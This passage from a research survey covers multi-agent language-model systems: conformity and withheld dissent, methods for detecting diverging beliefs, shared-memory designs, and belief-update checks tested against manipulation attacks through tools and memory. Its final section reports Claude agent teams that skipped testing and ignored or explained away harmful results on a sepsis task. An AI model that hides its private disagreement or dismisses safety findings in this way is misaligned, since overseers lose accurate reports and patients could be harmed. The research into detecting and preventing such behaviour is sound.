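An agent's public statement could also predict a later private change. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8 percent of those that endorsed the false answer in public gave it in private after the round, compared with 1.8 percent of those that rejected it. The agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering, so this doesn't show that the public statement caused the change.

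### Withheld dissent and recovery

Compliance and acceptance can both prevent a group from correcting a mistake. Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model of how they interact. It has three rates:

- The withholding rate $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer.
- The internalisation rate $a$ is how often an agent that does this also adopts the answer in private.
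- The net correction rate $\gamma$ measures how much more often open disagreement leads agents to the right answer than away from it.

Suppose almost every agent has the wrong answer. In each round, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied by

$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The term $ca$ is the loss from agents that adopt the majority's answer, and $(1-c)\gamma$ is the gain from agents that disagree openly. If $\gamma$ is positive, the minority grows as long as the withholding rate is below the critical value

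$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the critical value is 0.55, so a group can recover only if agents withhold their disagreement less than 55 percent of the time. If $a$ is only 0.1, the critical value rises to 0.86. Silence does less damage when agents keep the right answer in private, because they may still voice it in a later round.

In tests on the hiring task, reasoning models withheld less than GPT-4o-mini but adopted the majority's answer more often. Turning off or reducing reasoning in six models improved the gain from discussion and did not increase internalisation in any of them. Agents withheld more when told that the team valued agreement.

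Mansuri and colleagues then tested four models while changing what the agents published. When the software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, discussion hardly improved accuracy. When it published the agents' private answers instead, the gain from discussion increased only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private.

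The term "withholding" can mislead, because Mansuri and colleagues count any round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the previous round. This includes agents that have since changed their minds, perhaps because another agent shared good evidence. In the reasoning models, the agent's private answer had also changed in most of the counted cases.

### Why the studies find opposite mismatches

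Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues mostly found agents that agreed in public but not in private, while Huang and colleagues mostly found agents that accepted a claim without stating it. The table compares the six studies.

| Study | Influence on the agents | Type of question | Private question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltaji and colleagues | Debate among five national personas | Opinion | Before and after the debate | Some agents change, others return to their own view |
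| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | A partner who is costly to contradict | Judgement call | Every round, with a promise of confidentiality | Public agreement without private agreement |
| YS | A group norm and a wish to fit in | Opinion | Before the discussion, with a promise of secrecy | Public agreement despite an assigned private belief |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | Scripted comments | Case with a correct answer | Before the comments | Public change, later private answer unknown |
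| Huang and colleagues | A false answer repeated in every round | Fact | Every round, with no mention of secrecy | Private change that agents seldom voice |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Other agents' answers and evidence | Decision with a correct answer | Every round, with a promise of secrecy | Public and private answers mostly move together |

Part of the conflict comes from when the researchers asked for agents' private answers. YS and Sheshanarayana and colleagues did so only before the group could influence the agents, so they could show that later statements differed from those answers, but not whether the private answers had changed too.

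The studies also classify vague messages differently. If an agent writes that both sides have raised interesting points, YS's scoring would probably treat this as neutral and therefore as conformity, while Huang and colleagues would count it as hedging rather than endorsement. The same message would raise measured public agreement in one study and lower it in the other. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, agents had to publish a definite answer, so they couldn't avoid the question.

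These differences don't explain the contrast between Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, who both asked agents for their private answers during the discussion. The type of influence is a more likely explanation. An agent that depends on its partner's goodwill has a reason to agree in public, but the partner's status isn't evidence about which decision is right. When several agents insist that a painter was born in Orchies, their claims could be evidence, and an agent has nothing to lose by disagreeing openly.

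An agent may also maintain its own view more easily if that view is in the prompt. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' prompts gave each agent a role with its own priorities, and YS's prompts stated the agent's belief outright. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' agents had to recall the right answer from the model's weights while their context repeated the wrong one.

The groups also differed in size, and the discussions ranged from two to 16 rounds. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that the length of interaction and the size of the majority both affect conformity. To separate the effects of social pressure and repeated claims, researchers would have to vary both within one experiment and keep the questions and measurements the same.

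### What a private answer reveals

An agent's private answer may differ from its public one for reasons other than privacy. The private question is a different prompt, and some of the difference may be random. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) asked GPT-4o the same hard science questions three times in isolation, and 22.4 percent of the pairs of answers disagreed. In a debate on a broader set of questions, where agents saw only each other's answers, they changed 46.9 percent of their own. But 55.1 percent of these changes were on questions where the agent also changed its answer after reconsidering alone.

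An experimenter therefore needs a comparison without social influence. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues included runs without pressure, in which only 2.8 percent of decisions differed, and Huang and colleagues included groups in which no agent argued for the false answer. Random variation can't explain the large effects in these two studies.

The wording of the question is harder to rule out as a cause. If a prompt promises confidentiality, a model may write what a character in that situation would typically confess. If it asks for an answer based on "what was discussed", as Huang and colleagues' prompt did, the agent may be more likely to repeat the group's view. Both wordings make the mismatch that the researchers found more likely.

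Huang and colleagues tested this by asking the same agents new questions at the same points in the saved conversations. The table shows how many agents gave the false answer at the end of discussions in which three agents argued for it.

| Question | False answers |
|---|---|
| Original private question | 58.8% |
| What do you yourself believe? | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages anonymised | 53.9% |
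| What did the group conclude? | 61.5% |

When asked for their own view, agents kept 86.4 percent of their false answers. Anonymising their messages made little difference, so they were not merely trying to stay consistent with what they had said earlier. 13.7 percent of agents reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as their own, so at least some distinguished their own view from the group's.

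Asking for the agent's own view lowered the share of false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 percent for Gemma 4, but left it almost unchanged for Mistral Small 3.2. Some of Gemma's original private answers were probably summaries of the discussion rather than its own views.

Huang and colleagues also checked the timing, because an agent could change its mind after speaking but before the private question. In 87.7 percent of turns where an agent gave a false private answer after the round, it had already given the same answer before the round. A judge from another model family agreed with the original judge on 87.5 percent of a sample of private answers, and correcting for their disagreements would lower the final rate from 60.5 to 57.8 percent. Public messages are harder to judge, and the researchers note that they may have missed some implicit endorsements.

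Mansuri and colleagues found that an agent's private answer was less likely to have moved to the majority's when they asked for the private and public answers in one reply than when they asked for the private answer in a separate call. The same round could therefore count as withheld dissent with the first method and as private acceptance with the second, especially for weaker models. One possible reason is that a form with separate lines for "private" and "public" suggests that the answers should differ. They chose separate calls and treat the private answers as measurements, not as proof of what a model believes.

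Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also cautiously describe off-the-record responses as a second kind of output to compare with public ones. A private answer is still evidence of belief in the operational sense, but the belief belongs to the model together with its current context. The discussions did not change the models' weights, so an agent asked about van de Cappelle without the conversation in its context would almost certainly stop answering "Orchies". If it had saved that answer in a shared store, it could retrieve it later.

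These experiments also compared answers only with other answers, not with actions. A stronger test at the shop would let each agent choose between rolling back and deleting files without any other agent seeing the choice.

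## Methods for detecting diverging beliefs

Letting each agent choose in secret would expose a divergence at the shop but also interrupt the repair. Developers can draw evidence from what the agents have written, how they answer separate questions, how they behave over many rounds, and the numbers inside the model. The written record is the easiest to collect because it already exists.

### Reading the transcript

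Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, sort the discrepancies in a team's dialogue into four types.

| Type | Definition | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One member believes something and another believes the opposite | The database agent thinks the disk is full, and the deployment agent thinks it has room |
| Omission | One member's picture of the task lacks something that another believes | The web agent doesn't know that the database is refusing connections |
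| Unsupported belief | Neither a teammate nor any established fact confirms or contradicts it | The web agent suspects an attack, and no log bears on the question |
| False belief | It conflicts with an established fact | The database agent thinks the disk is full, but a measurement shows free space |

The method takes a transcript and produces a running record of each member's beliefs, goals and commitments, along with a count of the discrepancies between them. It cannot identify false beliefs without an established fact to check against.

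In the study, twenty teams of two human players played a video game and talked over an audio channel. One player had text descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the other had binoculars but no descriptions. Each team played four eight-minute levels. A language model helped transcribe the conversations, people checked the transcripts, and another language model then identified 1,447 discrepancies, most of them omissions, with between 44 and 176 per team.

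A team's average number of discrepancies on the first three levels predicted its number on the fourth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean that some teams always have more discrepancies than others. They also compared the game scores of two teams. The team with more discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 and the other scored 8, but two teams are too few to show that discrepancies harm performance.

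The researchers did not report asking the players what they believed, so a player who knew a fact but didn't mention it could count as not knowing it.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, examined how much a transcript leaves out. In six recorded dialogues, one person searched a building while another gave directions from an incomplete map. Using only the transcript, three language models and a pair of people tracked both speakers' beliefs, goals and commitments through 1,142 utterances. The researchers compared the results with records made by people who had also watched video of the search.

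Records that people made from the transcript differed from the video-based record 1,578 times, compared with 1,265 times for o3-mini's records and 3,398 for Claude Sonnet 4's. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a searcher who silently looks into a room learns something that the dialogue doesn't show. The counts are rough because language models made the comparisons. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, between 52 and 88 percent of the reported discrepancies were real, depending on who had made the record and which model judged it.

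A developer can log everything that enters an AI agent's context, which is impossible with people. But researchers would still have to show that the discrepancies a detector finds match the agents' private answers and predict failures better than a simpler measure, such as the team's past error rate. A detector that runs on the same model as the agents may also make the same assumptions they do when filling gaps in the transcript.

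Comparing the wording of messages is an unreliable way to detect diverging beliefs, because agents can give similar reasons for different decisions or reach the same decision for different reasons. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) scores the similarity of agents' written reasoning separately from their decisions about whether to keep or remove a piece of online content.

### Asking each agent separately

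Sometimes the transcript contains no sign of a disagreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old system written in the language Lua, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch.

To detect diverging beliefs, Liu and colleagues have a model read the transcript and the participants' public roles, then write multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed. Each participant answers alone. If two of them choose different options, they disagree on that point, so no model has to judge whether differently worded answers conflict.

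The researchers tested this on 300 invented dialogues with planted disagreements that the speakers never discussed. A language model played the participants and answered the questions for them. When GPT-5.4 listed the disagreements it could see in the transcript, it found 36.1 percent of the planted ones, and 29.6 percent of its suggestions were right. With questions, it found 57.7 percent, and 44.7 percent of its suggestions were right. All nine models tested both ways did better with questions. Questions work better because the answers draw on goals and assumptions that are not in the transcript, but GPT-5.4 still missed more than 40 percent of the planted disagreements.

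The method also worked with people. In 18 real meetings, a small model trained to write such questions revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced. It is unknown how many disagreements the model missed.

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracks agents' beliefs over a longer task. Its software pauses a simulation at set points and questions an agent without adding the exchange to the shared record. A developer can then replay the simulation with one thing changed, such as the documents an agent has read, the notes it can see, the order in which agents act or the wording of the question. Comparing the two runs helps show why a belief changed, which a single answer cannot show.

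The test case was an invented child who suddenly develops obsessive behaviour after an infection. Agents built on GPT-4o played a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, and all wrote to the same medical record. A separate lab agent held the test results and released each one only if a doctor agent ordered the test. PANDAS is a diagnosis that attributes such symptoms to a streptococcal infection, a link that doctors dispute. PANS is a broader label for the same sudden onset, whatever the cause. The table shows how the paediatrician agent answered at three points.

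| Version | Encounter 1 | Encounter 3 | Encounter 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether an infection is the trigger | Sceptical | Sceptical | Neutral |
| Same question, after a bulletin calling the syndrome a research focus | Sceptical | Neutral | Believes |
| Asked to list ten diagnoses first | Viral throat infection | PANS | PANDAS |
| Asked for the top diagnosis, then for its stance | Sceptical | Sceptical | Believes |

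The wording of the question affected the reported belief about as much as new evidence did, so anyone comparing agents should ask them all the same question in the same form.

Early notes in the record also had a lasting influence, even when later evidence contradicted them, and hiding the notes reduced it. In another experiment, the researchers changed the order in which the specialists saw the child. The paediatrician became most convinced of an infectious cause when the rheumatologist came early. But the lab released only the results of tests that someone had requested, so changing the sequence could also have changed the evidence, and the shift in belief may not be due to sequence alone.

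These results come from one invented case, and the order test used three runs for each of six orders. Replays normally reuse saved responses, so they reproduce a run exactly but don't show whether the agent would give the same answer in a new call. Asking each of the shop's three agents five questions at ten points would take 150 extra calls. Questioning also misses disagreements the questions don't cover, and private answers have the weaknesses already described.

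### Disagreement caused by missing information

If agents answer with probabilities, a developer can measure how far apart they are. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all pairs of agents. For two agents with beliefs $b_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(b_i, b_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(b_i \| m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(b_j \| m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_i + b_j)$$

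where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if the beliefs are identical and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if each agent rules out everything the other considers possible. It measures agreement, not accuracy.

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, ask whether a gap between agents' beliefs is worth further discussion. In their framework, some differences remain because an agent lacks the information to tell certain possibilities apart, and more discussion will not remove them. Ordinary averaging instead treats differences between agents as noise around a common answer.

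An extra agent, the critic, combines the others' beliefs into a target. The framework then adjusts the target for each agent by averaging the probabilities of any possibilities that the agent cannot distinguish. For agent $a$ and possibility $w$, this projection is

$$P_a(\mu)(w) = \frac{1}{|[w]_a|}\sum_{w' \in [w]_a} \mu(w')$$

where $\mu$ is the critic's target and $[w]_a$ is the set of possibilities that look the same to agent $a$ as $w$ does.

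Suppose the critic at the shop assigns a probability of 80 percent to the new release as the cause, 10 percent to a network fault and 10 percent to a full disk. The database agent cannot tell the release from a network fault using its log, since either could leave connections open. Its projected target is therefore 45 percent for the release, 45 percent for a network fault and 10 percent for a full disk. The table shows two answers the agent might give.

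| Database agent's answer (release, network, disk) | Divergence from the critic's target | Divergence from its projected target | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.085 | 0 | Show it the record of releases |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.31 | 0.28 | Recheck the disk or discuss the evidence |

Kostka and Chudziak simulated three agents, one of which had outdated knowledge of a technology. After 30 rounds, that agent's beliefs diverged by 0.0000031 from its projected target and by 0.0029 from the critic's target. They conclude that the agent needs better information, not more discussion.

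However, the critic's target is partly an average of the agents' beliefs. At the start, an agent that matched its projection exactly would have been about 0.07 from the target, so most of the gap disappeared during the simulation. Two of the three agents could not distinguish "recent data confirm that the technology works" from "uncertain". Averaging with them gradually wore away this distinction, which the best-informed agent could make. Developers looking for missing information should measure the gap before the agents start to converge.

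The framework also assumes that an agent gives equal probability to possibilities it cannot distinguish. A real database agent may know that releases cause more failures than network faults do, and so consider the release the more likely cause even without evidence from its log. The method needs a fixed list of possible causes, well-calibrated probabilities and a description of which possibilities each agent can distinguish, but no access to the model's internals. Kostka and Chudziak tested it only in simulations with numbers they supplied, not with language models.

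### Behaviour over many rounds

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks only at what agents do. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 200 and every agent guesses 10, the total of 100 is too low. If they all then move to 30, the total of 300 is too high. The agents therefore have to react differently from one another to succeed.

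Riedl measures how well two agents' current guesses, $X_i$ and $X_j$, predict the pair's next guesses, $T$, and splits that information into four parts:

$$I(X_i, X_j; T) = U_i + U_j + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}$$

The unique parts, $U_i$ and $U_j$, are information that only one of the agents provides. Redundancy is information that either agent provides alone, as when both always make the same guess. Synergy is information available only from both agents together. The two fair coins discussed earlier are an example of pure synergy, since neither coin alone shows whether they differ.

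Another measure covers the whole group. It subtracts what the individual agents reveal about the group's next error from what the group's current error reveals:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$. A positive result suggests that the agents complement each other. A negative result is harder to interpret because strong redundancy can lower the score enough to hide synergy. For example, if ten agents behave identically, and each provides 0.5 bits of information about the next error, the same as the whole group, the score is $0.5 - 10 \times 0.5 = -4.5$.

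To rule out coincidence, Riedl recalculated the measures on shuffled data, sometimes mixing up which agent made which guess and sometimes shifting the agents' guesses in time relative to one another. Riedl also used a separate statistical test to check whether agents kept to consistent roles.

The main experiment gave 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents one of three prompts: plain instructions, an assigned personality, or a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy appeared with all three prompts. The joint behaviour of three agents reliably helped predict the group's error only with the last prompt. Groups given that prompt also had the most distinct roles, but success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups that had both did better.

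The method needs only a log of actions, but the log must be long. In the test based on the group's error, about 3.5 percent of individual groups gave a significant result, no more than the 5 percent expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so the measure is of little use for judging any one team. Riedl also reduced every guess to "high" or "low" to get usable estimates, and studied only one task.

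Nor does complementary behaviour reveal different beliefs, since agents can coordinate with or without agreeing.

### Looking inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes text. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used activations to study agents that give in to a majority. An agent completes a sentence such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To answer "Madrid", it has to work out that the country is Spain, a word that no one in the conversation uses. Three scripted agents then answer "Rome", and the first agent answers again.

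As the second answer begins, the researchers translate the model's intermediate layers into a ranking of words the model is disposed to produce. They record how often the unstated link, here "Spain", ranks in the top 100, and subtract the rate for an unrelated name. A score of 0 means the two appear equally often. The table covers agents that switched to the majority's wrong answer.

| Model | Gave in | Reading | Gave in with earlier answer hidden | Reading with earlier answer hidden |
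|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Many agents that had switched to the majority's answer still represented a step towards their original one. Ni and Zou don't call this a belief, because the question was still in the agents' context, and a model can work out "Spain" from it without holding that Madrid is the right answer. When they artificially strengthened the link, the original answer became the most likely one in up to 41 percent of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19 percent for the larger, but almost never for Gemma or Llama. The capital-city example is only an illustration, because agents rarely switched to the majority's answer on such questions. Most of the evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities.

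A low reading is even less informative, because readings fell to nearly zero in three of the four models when a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, although nothing had persuaded them. In the first round of open debates, votes based on activations were slightly less accurate than the agents' stated answers.

Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one particular fact from a model's activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probes recovered hidden facts about games, such as an opponent's strategy, more accurately than the models reported them in four of five cases. In simple repeated games, acting on what the probes found would have earned more than the models' actual moves about 95 percent of the time. The activations contained information that the models neither reported accurately nor used well. This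 information does not count as a belief if a belief is defined as what an agent answers or acts on.

Probes can also become unreliable during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers to general questions in Gemma 3. After a long conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe still worked on basic science, but its readings for questions about consciousness had reversed. When the model played both sides of an argument, the readings flipped each time it switched roles. A debate between agents could have the same effect.

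In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of agreement in the activations of two copies of a model that argued from opposing positions. Within a single conversation, the signal changed direction on more than half of the turns and did not reliably follow what the agents said. It became regular only when the researchers averaged it over many conversations, so it does not help detect disagreement in a single one.

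Activation methods require access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually offer for their leading models. Probes also need training examples with known answers.

### The methods at the shop

Three situations at the shop show how the methods differ.

- **Same words, different beliefs:** The web agent and the database agent both write "connections are the problem". The web agent thinks the limit is too low, while the database agent thinks the new release never closes its connections.
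- **Different words, same belief:** One agent writes "requests time out at the database" and the other writes "no free slots". Both would answer that the connections have run out.
- **Shared false belief:** All three agents think the disk is full because of yesterday's alarm.

No study has compared the methods on the same incident, so the table's entries are inferred from their designs. Exposing the shared false belief requires a new measurement of the disk, because none of the methods can detect it from the agents alone. Source lineage could still show that all three answers trace back to one alarm.

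| Evidence | Same words, different beliefs | Different words, same belief | Shared false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Probably misses the difference | May report a contradiction that isn't there | Finds it only if given a disk measurement |
| Separate questions | Find the difference if one asks what to repair | Show that the answers match | Show agreement but not the error |
| Probabilities and a critic | Find the difference if the list separates the two causes, and may show who lacks evidence | Show little or no divergence | Show little or no divergence |
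| Behaviour over time | May show different repairs, but only over many incidents | May show similar repairs, but not why | May show that all the agents delete files, but not that they are wrong |
| Activations | May show that the agents represent different causes | May show that they represent the same cause | May show that one agent still represents another cause, but not which cause is right |

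## Recording disagreement and acting on it

Once a developer knows that the shop's agents disagree, the notebook has to keep a record of the disagreement until someone settles it. Two bare notes, "disk full" and "disk has room", are not enough. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* points out that agents have no principled way to choose between incompatible entries when the store has no rule for replacing one with the other.

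### What a record has to hold

A useful record of the dispute would hold six things.

| Field | One claim | The rival claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The disk is full | The disk is 40 percent full |
| Holder | Database agent | Deployment agent |
| Evidence | An alarm | A measurement |
| Confidence | 60 percent | 95 percent |
| Time of the evidence | Yesterday, 4 p.m. | Today, 2:20 p.m. |
| Rival | Link to the measurement | Link to the alarm |

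A recorded claim should include the time of its evidence rather than the time it was written down, because a note written this morning may copy yesterday's alarm. It should also name the agent that holds the claim, so that another agent can ask whether it still believes it.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a store in which agents can add or retract claims but never erase them. If two active claims give different values for something that can have only one, the software lists both in a "conflict set". An agent may pick one value for its own task without changing the record.

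Volkov and colleagues compared StateFuse with a store that keeps only the latest value, using 282 questions about conflicting facts. Accuracy was 97.5 percent with both, since the latest value was often the right one. StateFuse showed the agent every conflict, while the other store showed none, but a simple list of all the values did as well as StateFuse. When the software declined to answer questions with close conflicts, accuracy fell to 64.9 percent, with 92 fewer right answers and at most one fewer wrong answer.

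Preserving conflicts was more useful when agents could investigate them. In a simulated task where every system had the same budget for checking facts, agents that could see the conflicts always succeeded. Agents that saw only one value succeeded 60 percent of the time and confidently acted on a wrong value the other 40 percent.

A store that keeps the most common value has a different weakness, because four copies of the same alarm override a single conflicting measurement. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead marks each entry as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. In its version for software projects, the claim with the stronger type of evidence wins. If the evidence is equally strong, the newer claim wins, and a language model decides only if the claims are still tied. The losing claim stays in the store with its new status.

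Zhou and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 75 questions with contradictory sources labelled only A, B and C. It answered 97 percent correctly, compared with 63 percent for a single agent and 61 percent for the best method based on voting, debate or a judge. Its results on four planning tasks were mixed.

### Keeping rival conclusions with probabilities

An agent can also record how likely each rival conclusion is. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that repeatedly times out. An agent that stores "the service has failed" stops calling it, so it never finds out that the service was only overloaded. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations and shows them to the agent.

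When an observation supports a conclusion with probability $p$, the software raises it to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence, as estimated by a language model. With $p = 0.7$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the new probability is 0.85. The formula treats every observation as independent, so two more copies of the same observation would raise it to 0.96.

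An observation that supports a rival conclusion cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, however well supported it was. New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9, so one misleading observation can put a wrong conclusion ahead of a well-founded one. The old conclusion remains visible, and later evidence can raise its score again.

The table compares versions of BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The LoCoMo score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

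| Version | ALFWorld tasks completed | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|---|
| Rival conclusions with probabilities | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| Rival conclusions, probabilities hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely conclusion | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| Best competing system | 54.0% | 41.0 |

The drop in performance when BeliefMem stores only a single conclusion probably overstates the value of keeping rival conclusions. According to Liao and colleagues, the best competing systems also store single conclusions, yet they did far better than this stripped-down version. BeliefMem's lead on ALFWorld also depends on how much experience the memory holds. It did best with 1,500 recorded examples, but at three of the six sizes tested it did worse than the best competitor.

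In a more direct test, researchers planted 102 wrong conclusions in memory, then supplied a random mix of accurate and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected the planted conclusions nearly twice as often as a memory that kept a single conclusion. All these tests used a single agent, so a team would also need to record who holds each belief.

### Checking a belief before it changes

Admission rules determine whether a claim may enter a shared store. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check on changes to an agent's recorded beliefs, in a design called the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS).

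EB-MAS stores beliefs in a graph, where links show how one belief depends on another. For example, "old files should be deleted" might depend on "the disk is full". The graph also records each belief's strength, uncertainty, evidence, source reliability and vulnerability to manipulation.

1. **Propose:** a language model reads an incoming message and drafts a change to the graph, with the evidence for it.
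2. **Verify:** software checks the sender, the time and the sources, and traces sources back to any common origin. It also looks for signs of pressure, such as urgency, appeals to authority or repetition without new evidence.
3. **Commit:** the software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it.

The largest change it allows in a belief's strength is

$$B = \eta\, Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

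where $Q$ is the quality of the evidence, $u$ is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, $r$ is the pressure in the message and $\eta$ sets the scale. Suppose a message urgently insists that the disk is full, with $\eta = 1$, $Q = 0.5$, $u = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$. The limit is then 0.2, so a proposed rise in strength from 0.3 to 0.9 stops at 0.5.

The limit in this formula shrinks as the agent's uncertainty grows, which is odd because a Bayesian agent usually changes its mind most when it is unsure. A very uncertain agent could therefore be slow to learn from good evidence.

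Li and colleagues have tested prototypes of EB-MAS. In one test, a GPT-4o-mini agent faced 240 attempts over four rounds to change its beliefs without enough evidence. Without protection, 74 harmful changes got through. A list of trusted sources reduced this to 24. EB-MAS stopped all of them and allowed all 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed its checks for shared sources and for accumulated small changes, 74 harmful changes got through again.

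But they had designed the attacks around exactly these weaknesses, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks. In another test, a simple list of trusted tools also stopped all 400 attacks made through tools and memory. The tests with language models did not examine a group of agents resolving a disagreement.

The paper also discusses objections to explicit belief records. Agents without them already do well on many tests of strategic interaction, and an extra layer may add errors, especially in short tasks. Automatic filters can be biased, as when harmful-speech detectors misjudge dialects. Recording how easily a person's beliefs can be changed threatens their mental privacy, and a platform could use the records to steer what people believe. The researchers respond that the design is meant for settings where uncertainty and accountability matter, and they suggest limited access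 to the records, short storage times and a right to contest them.

### A coordinator with a shared picture

Agents' plans can also become incompatible without any agent recording a false claim. *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective* (Park, Kang and Kwon, ICML 2026) describes how agents that each see part of a task make locally sensible decisions that gradually stop fitting together. The paper's system, DriCo, adds a coordinator that combines the agents' partial views into a shared context.

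According to *DriCo* (2026), the project's web page, the coordinator measures drift by checking for incompatible goals, duplicated goals and agents that repeat the same actions in a loop. If drift exceeds a threshold, the coordinator revises the shared context and asks the affected agents for new goals. In training, it learns to prefer contexts that lead to less drift.

The tests used LLM-Overcooked, a version of a cooking game with new kitchens and recipes. With the small model Qwen-2.5 7B, DriCo completed 55 percent of tasks in the Forced Coordination setting and made 70 percent of the possible progress, more than any system it was compared with. Removing the shared context hurt performance more than removing the interventions or the training. DriCo also reduced drift, but this is less impressive because training rewarded it. The drift score covers only goals and actions, so agents with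 different beliefs would show zero drift if their plans happened to be compatible.

A coordinator can combine only what the agents report. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. They compared a single agent, a lead agent that could delegate reading to workers, and a lead agent that had to delegate it. The table averages results for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, at similar cost.

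| | Single agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents together read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead or single agent | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Requiring the agents to delegate helped them find more conflicting figures, but most of these conflicting pairs were lost when workers reported to the lead. When one worker had read both figures, the team flagged 34.2 percent of conflicts, compared with 22.5 percent for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, the team flagged only 10.0 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for a single agent.

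Workers may reasonably leave out a figure that looks unremarkable on its own. Having them report figures and sources in a fixed format, in addition to a summary, might preserve more of these figures, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Agents would still miss some conflicts, because the single agents flagged only about a third of the conflicts for which they had read both figures.

### Making someone responsible

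Even if a record shows a conflict clearly, each agent may leave it for another to resolve. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern, called diffusion of responsibility, in teams built on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Both had a safety goal that conflicted with a business goal.

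On the sepsis task, teams running Claude Mythos Preview had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent on the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models. Stronger models did not consistently have larger gaps. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or called it another agent's job. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84 percent of the average safety gap on the sepsis task, but only 16 percent on the recommender task, where the effect could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the percentages don't prove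 what caused the gap.

The table shows each arrangement's gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One agent named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

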